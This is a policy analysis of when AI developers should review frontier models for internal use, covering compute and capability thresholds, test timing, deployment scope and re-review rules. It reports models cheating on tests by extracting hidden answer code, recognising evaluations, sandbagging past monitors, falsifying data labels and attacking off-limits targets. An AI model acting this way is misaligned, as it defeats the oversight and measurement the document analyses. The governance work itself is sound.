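Words such as "extensively" and "large-scale" leave each developer to decide when internal use of a model is serious enough for a review. Numbers such as training compute and capability test scores look more objective. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. The usual method is to select models for testing based on their compute, then use the test results to decide which of them need a full review.

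### From compute to tests to review

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers apply this method. Some exempt models trained with less than a set amount of compute, unless a model has a worrying speciality, such as training mainly on biological sequences. Developers run automated tests on larger models, which they can complete within days. A model that scores well below the frontier on these tests usually needs no further assessment.

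A model that makes a big jump gets slower tests. Assessors may check whether it has a skill that most attackers lack, such as working out why a laboratory experiment failed. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks. In the most realistic tests, novices attempt a safe simulation of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. These studies are too expensive to run for every model.

Laws mostly use compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts this with Executive Order 14110, a Biden-era order that required developers to report to the government at 10²⁶ operations and that President Trump has since revoked. California and New York also use 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the European threshold but below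 the American ones.

Compute works well as a first filter. A model crosses a compute limit during training, before anyone can use it for practical work, so Mythos Preview's review would have been due before 24 February. But all new frontier models will cross the limit, including experimental versions that the developer soon abandons, so crossing it gives no reason to examine one model more closely than another. The limit also can't distinguish a public model from its helpful-only version, because the two differ very little in training compute.

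### What training compute misses

Compute limits are based on the assumption that models trained with more operations are more capable and more dangerous. That assumption becomes less reliable as training methods improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how more efficient methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so the models that fall under a fixed limit become more capable each year. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to new tasks, adds to the problem because it typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A company could fine-tune a model on the company's code and make it much better at internal work while barely changing the total compute.

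A developer can also reach frontier capability while staying below the limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four methods from Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using an unusually large amount of compute at run time. For example, the developer might let the model reason for longer, or have it write many answers and keep the best. None of the legal regimes that *Beyond Training* compared imposes a duty based on run-time compute.

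*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining training and run-time compute in one measure, a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth of the compute but run with ten times as much would get the same score. The paper calls this measure imperfect. Another problem with using it as a trigger is that a developer knows the training compute in advance but the run-time compute only after deciding how to use the model. A model could cross the limit months after training because staff had started running it with more compute.

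Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that capability can grow faster without faster growth in compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in development, but considered this figure very uncertain. Outsiders cannot check the estimates properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

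### Why a capability threshold needs another trigger

Capability is closer than compute to what a reviewer wants to know, but nobody knows that a model has crossed a capability threshold until someone tests it. If a rule required a review of every model that can break into well-defended systems, but nothing required developers to test for that ability, a developer that never ran the test would never have to hold the review. A capability threshold therefore cannot start the process, and another rule has to set when the test is due.

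OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents used only inside the company if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". OpenAI needs at least some test results to judge whether an internal agent meets that threshold, whereas it already knows which models it plans to release. Developers usually have some results because they run quick benchmarks during training for their own purposes, but outsiders cannot rely on tests that developers run only when they choose to.

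Regulators face a worse version of this problem. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators need to know a model's compute, capabilities or use to establish that the law covers it, but often cannot demand this information until they have done so. The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 has the same weakness, since it measures only models that developers submit.

A rule can avoid this circularity by requiring the developer to test at a point that is easy to identify without knowing the test result, such as the end of a training run, a fixed date or a model's first connection to internal tools.

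### When to test

The companies whose policies METR compared in December 2025 had chosen different points for testing. Two cases from 2026 show what a test before internal use looks like.

| When the test is due | Examples | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| At a checkpoint or the end of a training run | Meta tests a first checkpoint; Google DeepMind may test after pretraining or post-training | Abilities that appear after more training or with better tools |
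| At fixed intervals | Naver tests every quarter; Microsoft tests at least every six months, as well as during and after pretraining | A model that enters use between two dates |
| Before internal use | Anthropic's 24-hour window for Mythos Preview; OpenAI's alignment tests for Astra | Harm during training or earlier tests |

Only tests at checkpoints can warn a developer before training ends. Such tests might have been useful in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents started seeking internet access during training. However, a half-trained model may fail a test because it has not yet learned to follow instructions, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a model's final capabilities are hard to predict from early snapshots. Developers therefore have good reason to act on a high checkpoint score, but can take little reassurance from a low one.

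Fixed intervals are the easiest to administer, and they catch gradual gains from fine-tuning and better tools. To catch such gains, Anthropic's policy in 2025 required a comprehensive assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. It counted months because Anthropic had no good measure of how much those improvements added. The policy also required an assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one assessed. But fixed intervals alone can miss a new model. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to its announcement in 42 days, so both could have happened between two quarterly tests.

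Testing a model before internal use gives a developer evidence in time to decide whether staff may use it. But some tests take longer than the time available. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that its measurements of task length typically take at least one to two weeks, while Anthropic's window for Mythos Preview lasted a day. A developer could run quick tests first and limit access to a small group until the slower ones are finished. The EU code of practice similarly calls for lighter tests at points that a company may define by time, compute, stage of development, user access or affordances, and for a fuller assessment if the results warrant it.

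### An early-warning level

Capability keeps growing between tests, so a test has to raise an alert before a model reaches the level that worries the reviewer. A hypothetical example shows how much earlier the alert has to come.

The example uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert would need, so the time horizon reflects task difficulty, not how long the model works. Suppose a regulator wants to catch models by the time their time horizon reaches a threshold T of 8 hours. The time horizon doubles every d months, and developers test every t months.

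The worst case is a model that scores just under the alert level. It raises no alert, and by the next test its time horizon has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). For that next test to catch it no later than T, the alert level must be:

**T / 2^(t/d)**

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in a quarter and 2.8 in half a year. The alert threshold therefore needs to be about 4.8 hours for quarterly tests and about 2.8 hours for half-yearly tests.

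If the review itself takes r months and has to finish before the model reaches T, the exponent becomes (t + r)/d. A one-month review lowers the alert level to 4 hours for quarterly tests and about 2.4 hours for half-yearly ones. The table also covers monthly tests and a case in which the time horizon doubles every two months.

| Tests | Doubling every 4 months, instant review | Doubling every 4 months, one-month review | Doubling every 2 months, instant review | Doubling every 2 months, one-month review |
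|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 6.7 hours | 5.7 hours | 5.7 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Quarterly | 4.8 hours | 4.0 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Half-yearly | 2.8 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.0 hour | 0.7 hours |

Four months is a realistic doubling time, while two months is a pessimistic assumption rather than a forecast. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives about 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 update, relying on a report in The Information. But METR's chart covers public models, and models inside a company may be improving faster. METR estimated a faster acceleration for Anthropic than the company had published, because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

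In this example, testing less often would create more work than it saved. With half-yearly tests, a one-month review and fast growth, the regulator would have to review every model that could do 42 minutes of expert work to catch those approaching 8 hours. Most of these models would be nowhere near the threshold. Monthly tests would allow a much higher alert level.

The formula can also be used to check a company's rule, such as Naver's promise to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. If performance meant task length and doubled every four months, a sixfold increase would take about ten months, so the quarterly test would come first unless a new model made a sudden leap.

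The formula's main weakness is that it assumes smooth growth. A new training run can produce a model that is already past both the alert level and the threshold at its first test. The formula therefore suits a model that a developer keeps improving, while a new model needs its own test before staff start using it.

### How reliable the measurements are

A real regulator would need a threshold well above 8 hours, because the leading models have already passed that level. But the measurements are weakest for long tasks. In September 2026, METR still warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite behind those estimates would take a person 8 hours or longer (METR, 2026). METR's November update added much longer tasks and, as Faisal reports, put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. Longer tasks have not solved the problem, though. The update, *AI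 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as also "getting harder to measure".

Cheating can make a bigger difference than the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the task. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

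| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

With a threshold of 16 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need a review under two of the three methods but not under the standard one. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Even with the standard method, the top of the confidence interval is eight times the bottom, which is three doublings, or a year of progress at the rate in the example. A law that used such a threshold would have to specify the scoring method and which end of the interval counts.

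Other problems make models look more capable than they are. METR (2026) found that errors in its estimates of how long people need for each task probably inflate the time horizons of the best models. One correction would lower them by about 30%, though the right figure could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that models manage much shorter tasks in real research, which is messier than a benchmark. METR (2026) also reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, so a single threshold would mean something different in each field.

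An overestimate leads to an unnecessary review, while an underestimate can let a dangerous model through. Underestimates usually come from weak elicitation, when testers fail to get a model's best performance because of poor prompts, missing tools or refusals. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound for this reason. On one of its tests of practical biology knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% without adjustment for refusals and 90% if refusals counted as correct answers. Only the second score was above OpenAI's warning level of 80%, and OpenAI took the cautious view and used it. Testing a helpful-only version would remove much of the guesswork.

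A regulator can allow for this error by lowering the alert level. If tests might understate a model's time horizon by a third, the alert level for quarterly tests and a one-month review falls from 4 hours to about 2.7 hours.

### Models that recognise tests

More careful testing may not help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage, and OpenAI published the results in Astra's system card. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, compared with 36% of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol.

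This apparently large improvement is hard to interpret because Astra often recognised that it was being tested. At one setting, it mentioned this in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given this awareness and the short testing period.

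A model that suspects it is being tested could also look worse than it is, because it might attack a target it believes is fake but leave a real one alone. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not tell how far this explained the attacks.

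More realistic tests seem to reduce test awareness. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, far below the rates Apollo saw but above the 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The main danger for a capability threshold is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test to appear less capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI had told the model to underperform, so the result doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted. The Frontier Model Forum did not yet consider spontaneous sandbagging a significant risk. But OpenAI's result does mean that a low score from a model like Astra is weaker evidence of low capability than the same score from a less capable model.

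### GPT-6 Astra's cyber classification

Despite these problems, a capability finding restricted work on GPT-6 Astra before its release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

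On 6 August 2026, after a few days of striking test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The controls included isolated test environments and limits on the model's network access and tools.

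OpenAI did not confirm the classification until 1 September, two days before release. If the restrictions had depended on confirmation, the paused work could have continued for almost four more weeks. A threshold is therefore much more useful if it takes effect when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

Confirmation took weeks partly because the existing tests were no longer hard enough. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it may have remembered some of the flaws from training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. It had also retired two tests for the lower level, High, because models had become too good at them.

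The strongest evidence came from experts who supervised Astra without giving it any ideas. Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still had to judge whether these results showed the ability its policy describes, and it chose the more cautious answer.

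The finding also led to a review before internal use. OpenAI says that new versions of Astra had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted access before staff could use them widely as coding agents. But the company introduced this step after internal work with Astra had begun. Because Astra was due for release, OpenAI's policy already required the tests that produced the finding. For a model with no release planned, the policy would have required them only if the company had first decided that the model was a substantial advance.

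A capability threshold also doesn't rank models by how they behave. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical, yet the model took part in the Hugging Face breach. In OpenAI's later simulation based on the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits targets in 56% of tests without its production safeguards. Astra, the more capable model, never did, although it may have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested.

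## Can the scope of internal use decide when a review is due?

GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face breach depended a lot on how OpenAI was running it, which a capability score does not measure. Deployment scope covers who or what uses a model, for which tasks, in what volume and with what permissions. California and New York already tie a review to scope by referring to "extensive" internal use, but neither state specifies how to measure it.

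There are at least seven candidates:

| Measure | Risk it tracks | Where the developer has a record | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of staff with access | Misuse or theft by insiders | Account and access lists | Give access to a few people who each run many agents |
| Number of agents | Actions that nobody has time to check | Logs of the platform that runs the agents | Merge agents into one long process, or spread them over several platforms |
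| Run-time compute | The total amount of work, and so the number of chances for harm | Scheduling and billing data, in tokens or chip-hours | Split the work between versions, or train a smaller model to imitate the larger one |
| Access to sensitive data | Leaks and harm to customers' privacy | Access-control settings | Let the agent work through an employee's account |
| Power to change code or start training runs | Sabotage and errors that outlast the model | Code repositories and job schedulers | Have an employee approve actions without reading them |
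| Absence of normal safeguards | Misuse, and harmful actions that a filter would stop | Settings for each version in use | Train the model to refuse less, so that there is no filter to remove |
| Reliance on the output | Mistakes that spread and are hard to undo | Records of merged code, staff surveys, automation ratings | Describe the model's work as help for a human author |

### Ten employees and 30,000 agents

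Headcount is the easiest of these to record but the worst guide to what a model is doing. Suppose a rule requires a review once 100 people in a company use a model. If ten employees each direct 3,000 agents, the rule does not apply, although 30,000 agents are at work. An employee who divided an eight-hour day equally among them would give each agent less than ten seconds of attention. If 3,000 employees in another company each direct ten agents, the total is the same, but each agent could get 48 minutes. The rule would require a review only in the second company, where people have far more time to notice a problem.

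The split is invented, but the total is realistic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, counting only its most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the figure at over 30,000 for the whole company. Neither article says how many employees were directing the agents, so the real ratio is unknown.

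Anthropic can count its agents because all their actions pass through an automatic monitor before they take effect. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. At that volume, the company depends on its automatic monitors, which have weaknesses. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

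A legal limit on the number of agents would be easy to manipulate, because it isn't clear what counts as one agent. A process that starts 50 helpers could count as one agent or as 51. Run-time compute avoids this problem, because it stays the same however the developer counts the agents. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report the share of internal run-time compute that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over a month. This share is informative but would make a poor trigger, because it can fall while use of the model grows, if use of other models grows faster. A running total of the model's run-time compute would be a better trigger.

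Headcount does help in gauging the risk of misuse, since every extra person with access to a helpful-only model might misuse it. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore ask developers to report roughly how many employees and contractors have each level of access, and how many can use versions with reduced filters. They would put these numbers in a confidential annex, since details of a company's defences could help a malicious insider.

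### Permissions and human review

A model can do serious damage with few users and little compute if it has the right permissions. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that lets a model analyse its users' behaviour, emotional responses and social connections to make its service more engaging. A few staff could run such a project, and it could affect millions of customers.

Permission to change code matters more for the risks in the 2026 incidents. Maheshwari and colleagues ask whether a model can run commands or modify code, whether it can extend its own access, and how much of its code goes into production without human review. They also ask what part it plays in decisions such as approving a training run or allocating computing power. A model that only advises on those decisions could shape the company's next model without having any technical permission to record.

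A developer could get around a rule about permissions by keeping a person in the process who approves everything. Charnock and colleagues address this by asking what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what method. They rank this among the four disclosures that would be most useful for the least burden. Real review is already hard to sustain, and a reviewer with a long queue has a strong incentive to approve changes quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code and human code review had become the bottleneck.

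### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype intended to measure its reliance on Claude. The company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated its research and development tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a human. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

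Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves roughly 64% done under close human direction, which was still the most common arrangement. Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured.

The index would not work as a trigger, although its rise is striking. Anthropic compiled it from its own internal records. If the company used Claude models for any of the rating, a model that misjudged how much direction a task needed could repeat the mistake across thousands of records, and one with hidden goals could understate its own role. Outside raters could check a sample if they had access to the same records, and Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. But if a high rating triggered a review, the company would also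 have a reason to prefer low ratings, and the distinction between close direction and supervision is easy to redefine.

The percentage is also ambiguous. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that the fraction of work done by AI does not reflect how AI changes what work a company does. Suppose staff keep doing the same 100 tasks and Claude leads 35 routine experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. If every task counts equally, Claude now leads 26% of the work without taking over any of the original tasks. A regulator would care whether that 26% was extra experiments or decisions about the next training run.

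Finally, the index describes a company's work rather than the particular model under review, so staff could switch from one Claude model to a much more dangerous one without changing the percentage.

Measuring how much AI speeds up research would have similar problems, and staff would have been using a model for months before anyone could estimate its effect. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according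 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Functional criteria or mechanical limits

Kwon and Casper describe a choice between functional criteria and mechanical limits. Functional criteria concern how a model is used, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria follow risk closely, but a regulator must depend on the developer's account. A mechanical limit caps a measurable quantity, such as the total run-time compute a model has used. This restricts how much an unreviewed model can do, and it is easier to verify and harder to game. However, the limit may not correspond to risk.

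A running total also gives a definite date for review, which is when the total passes its limit. This is useful because, as Kwon and Casper point out, a model may move gradually from experiments into daily use without a moment that anyone would call deployment.

A mechanical limit can badly miss the risk. Suppose the limit is 10 billion tokens, the word fragments in which developers count a model's output. If each agent produces 50 tokens a second, 30,000 agents would reach the limit in under two hours, but a single agent working without a break would take more than six years, even if it had permission to start training runs.

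Kwon and Casper draw the contrast a little too sharply, though. Some functional criteria are as easy to check from records as a compute total. When a company gives a model permission to change its training code, someone changes a setting on a particular day, and an auditor can look it up. But whether the company "relies" on a model is a matter of judgement that an auditor can't settle from logs. A regulator could therefore use functional criteria for permissions and safeguards, use a mechanical limit for volume, and treat reliance with more caution.

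Either way, somebody has to see the records. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily confirm a report about internal use, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because the report creates a written record for later disputes. That seems optimistic after California's difficulty in getting documents from OpenAI. Direct access is more reassuring, and they cite a precedent in which METR examined the strongest in-house models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment across the industry.

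### Proposals from researchers

Stix and colleagues propose that companies control the scope of internal use in advance. A written policy would specify who may use a highly advanced model and under what conditions, with levels of access based on need and possibly security clearance. Two internal bodies, a deployment team and an overseeing board, would supervise these decisions and enforce the policy. The company would test for scheming before internal use and prepare a system card for selected staff and government agencies. Under such a policy, a move to a wider level of access would be a convenient trigger for review, because someone would have to approve it and reviewers would not have to infer it from usage statistics. But the company would still define the levels and appoint the people who enforce them.

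Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy start by comparing an internal system with the developer's public models. Under their guide, the system needs a risk report if it is riskier than anything the developer has released. It may be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safety features, or was trained with a new method that makes hidden goals harder to rule out, for instance because the model no longer reasons in human language. With this test, nobody has to keep updating a numerical threshold, and developers don't have to write a report when staff use an ordinary released model in an ordinary way.

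However, the comparison has two weaknesses. First, a developer that releases a riskier model raises the threshold for its internal ones. Second, under the guide, a minor change such as adding a single new tool does not by itself bring a system into scope. Most new tools are harmless, but this exemption could also cover a tool for starting training runs. The report is supposed to include details of permissions, yet a released model with a dangerous new permission might not need a report.

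Charnock and colleagues avoid this gap by counting a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" that materially shape the developer's research or infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use it. These tasks include machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models and safety research. A rule that required a full review before every such task could therefore delay a good deal of useful safety work.

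### A draft definition of "extensive internal use"

The word "extensive" needs a definition mainly for the less obvious cases. Leaving aside exempt tests, a developer could be said to use a model extensively when any of these conditions is true:

1. **Permissions.** The model can change production or training code, start training runs, alter access controls or monitoring, or read customers' private data, and no person checks and approves each action.
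2. **Safeguards.** Staff use the model for practical work without the safeguards that the company applies to its public products.
3. **Volume.** The model has used more than a set amount of run-time compute. The total includes every version built on the same base model.
4. **Reliance.** The company puts the model's output into a product, or into the training or evaluation of another model, before a qualified person has checked it.

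The review would be due before the developer meets any of these conditions, none of which depends on the number of staff. For permissions and safeguards, that means before someone changes a setting. For volume, the developer would have to forecast its use, which it already does when it allocates chips. Reliance is the least precise condition, but an auditor could sample merged code and training data to see who had checked them.

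The table applies the definition to invented cases and compares it with simpler rules. Its limit of 10 billion tokens is about what 330 agents produce in a week at 50 tokens a second. Setting a real limit would require evidence about how companies work.

| Case | Rule of 100 staff | Limit of 10 billion tokens | Draft definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety study: ten researchers run 20 agents for four weeks on a helpful-only model | No review | No review, at 2.4 billion tokens | No full review if the study meets the terms of the testing exemption |
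| Coding assistant: 3,000 staff each use a million tokens a day | Review | Review on the fourth day | Review before the roll-out |
| One agent that can start training runs | No review | Review after six years | Review before it gets the permission |
| Ten employees with 3,000 agents each | No review | Review within two hours | Review before the agents start |

The coding assistant meets the volume condition even if engineers carefully check everything it writes. Because customers already use the product, the reviewer could rely on the findings from the release and look only at what is different inside the company, so the requirement is less harsh than it may seem. The agent that starts training runs is due for review because it has permission to do so, even if only one person ever uses it.

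The definition would also have covered OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which was not internal deployment under the company's own stages because the model was still in isolation. At the same assumed speed, the 10,000 agents would have passed the limit in under six hours.

### The cost to research, and a testing exemption

A rule like this would slow some research. Kwon and Casper warn that a research exemption could burden legitimate work and discourage useful experiments if it is too narrow, and that companies will exploit it if it is too broad.

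Restricting AI agents could harm safety research more than other research. In a sample week in July, safety received about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that AI was driving, according to Raj. If that week was typical, safety teams depend on agents more than other teams do, though Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of safety work. The paperwork should be manageable. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the reporting burden to come at the start, when a developer must list its internal models.

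A limited exemption could protect most studies. Before starting, the researchers would record the question, the versions they will use, the people involved, a compute limit and an end date. The model would stay in an isolated environment under monitoring, and a named person would have the authority to stop it. Staff could keep the findings but not the model's other output. For example, they could publish how often the model lied but could not merge code it wrote. The ten-person study would qualify and could begin the same day.

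The exemption would cover only the full review. The containment requirements would still apply, since the Hugging Face breach began with a test.

A developer could still abuse the exemption. It could describe everyday programming as a study of how well the model programs, and keep the code. It could run one study after another, each within its limits, until the model had been in constant use for a year. It could also call almost anything safety research, since safety research can have commercial uses too. A better monitor for agents, for example, makes it easier to use more of them. Adding up the compute of all studies on the same base model would make serial studies less attractive. An auditor could also compare the studies' output with the code and data the company later used.

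However, no auditor could trace ideas. A researcher who learns a better training method from a model in an exempt study can remember it and write the code by hand later. If a model is valuable mainly for its ideas, an exempt study could give the company much of the benefit of internal deployment without a full review.

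## When should a model already in use be reviewed again?

A review before extensive use covers the model as it is at the time. Staff may then keep training it, connect it to more tools and give it wider permissions. Kwon and Casper point out that the model can also split into variants for different jobs that develop separately, or join a group of agents that behaves in ways no single agent did. A company usually gives a released model a new version number when it changes, because customers need stable products, but an internal model can go through all these changes under one name.

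A rule can require a new review after a material change (one large enough to undermine the conclusions of the last review), on a fixed date, or after an incident. Current rules use all three, but several apply only to models that outsiders can use.

### Material changes

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the EU's most detailed rule on changes. A company that has signed the code prepares a Model Report before placing a model on the market, explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". Examples of what could undermine it include further training, access to additional tools, more run-time compute, new uses and incidents.

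The Model Report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For instance, a company might write that the risk is acceptable only while a person approves every training run the model proposes. If the company later drops that requirement, it has to update the report, and it has little room to dispute whether the change is "material".

The deadline is looser for internal use. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish a full assessment and update the report before offering the changed version on the market. In other cases, it should update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for an update. A developer could therefore give an internal agent new permissions and finish the update weeks later. This assumes that the code covers the model, which is still an open question for models that are never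 released. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume such models are exempt.

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides that a model is "substantially modified" enough to need new disclosures. The developer sets those criteria itself. Kwon and Casper found the same provision in New York's RAISE Act. In California, however, the disclosures are due only when the developer gives the modified model to a third party. A company could therefore set strict criteria and still not have to publish anything about a model that only its staff use.

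In both Europe and the United States, the developer judges whether a change is material. The EU code's commitment on risk responsibility makes this judgement somewhat more independent by encouraging companies to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) says that the rule on who holds these responsibilities needs clarification more than any other part of the commitment.

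The EU's AI Office can now check a developer's judgement. On 29 August 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information, some about how companies monitor models already on the market (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). These powers should discourage companies from hiding a large change, but an honest developer can still overlook a series of small changes.

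### Small changes that add up

Suppose a company reviews a model again only if a single change raises its score by more than 10%. Engineers fine-tune the model every week, and each update raises its score by 3%. After 13 weeks, the score is about 47% higher than it was originally (1.03¹³ ≈ 1.47), but no update was large enough to trigger a review.

The company can close this gap by comparing each update with the last reviewed version. The total gain is 9.3% after three weeks and 12.6% after four, so the fourth update triggers a review. The company then measures later gains from the newly reviewed version. The table compares four rules over the same 13 weeks, assuming that each review is instant.

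| A review is due | Reviews in 13 weeks | Largest gain before a review |
|---|---|---|
| When a single change exceeds 10% | None | 47%, and still rising |
| Every 13 weeks | One, in week 13 | 47% |
| When the total since the last review exceeds 10% | Three, in weeks 4, 8 and 12 | 12.6% |
| When the total since the last review exceeds 25% | One, in week 8 | 27% |

Under the EU code, at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, is appropriate for most model evaluations. With weekly gains of 3%, a 10% limit would make the next review due as soon as the last one ended, while a 25% limit would leave about a month between reviews. The count must restart from the version examined, not the version in use when the review ends, or four weeks of changes would go unreviewed each time. Reviewers could also save time by looking only at what has changed, since the code lets a company reuse any parts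 of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

The choice of baseline matters for other rules too. Maheshwari and colleagues want a new risk report whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If the developer compares each version with the previous week's, it may never have to write a new report. The EU code, which makes concessions for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, handles this better. The reference model must either have completed the full assessment itself or have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. A new version that passed only by comparison therefore can't serve as the reference for the next one, which seems to prevent a developer from getting a long series of slightly different versions through by comparing each with the last.

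The example is simpler than any real case because it treats capability as one number. A model has many abilities, and an average can hide a change in the one that matters. If a company tracks ten skills with equal weight and the model's hacking score doubles while the others stay the same, the average rises by exactly 10%, which is not above the limit. Percentage gains are also misleading near the top of a test, where a model that goes from 98% to 99% has improved its score by about 1% but halved its failures. Measurements as uncertain as METR's time horizons can't detect weekly gains of 3%.

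Adding up training compute would be an easier way to decide when to review a model again, but fine-tuning usually adds so little that it would rarely reach a percentage limit, and giving the model a new tool adds none. SB 53 uses total compute to determine whether a model is large enough to be covered, counting the original training together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

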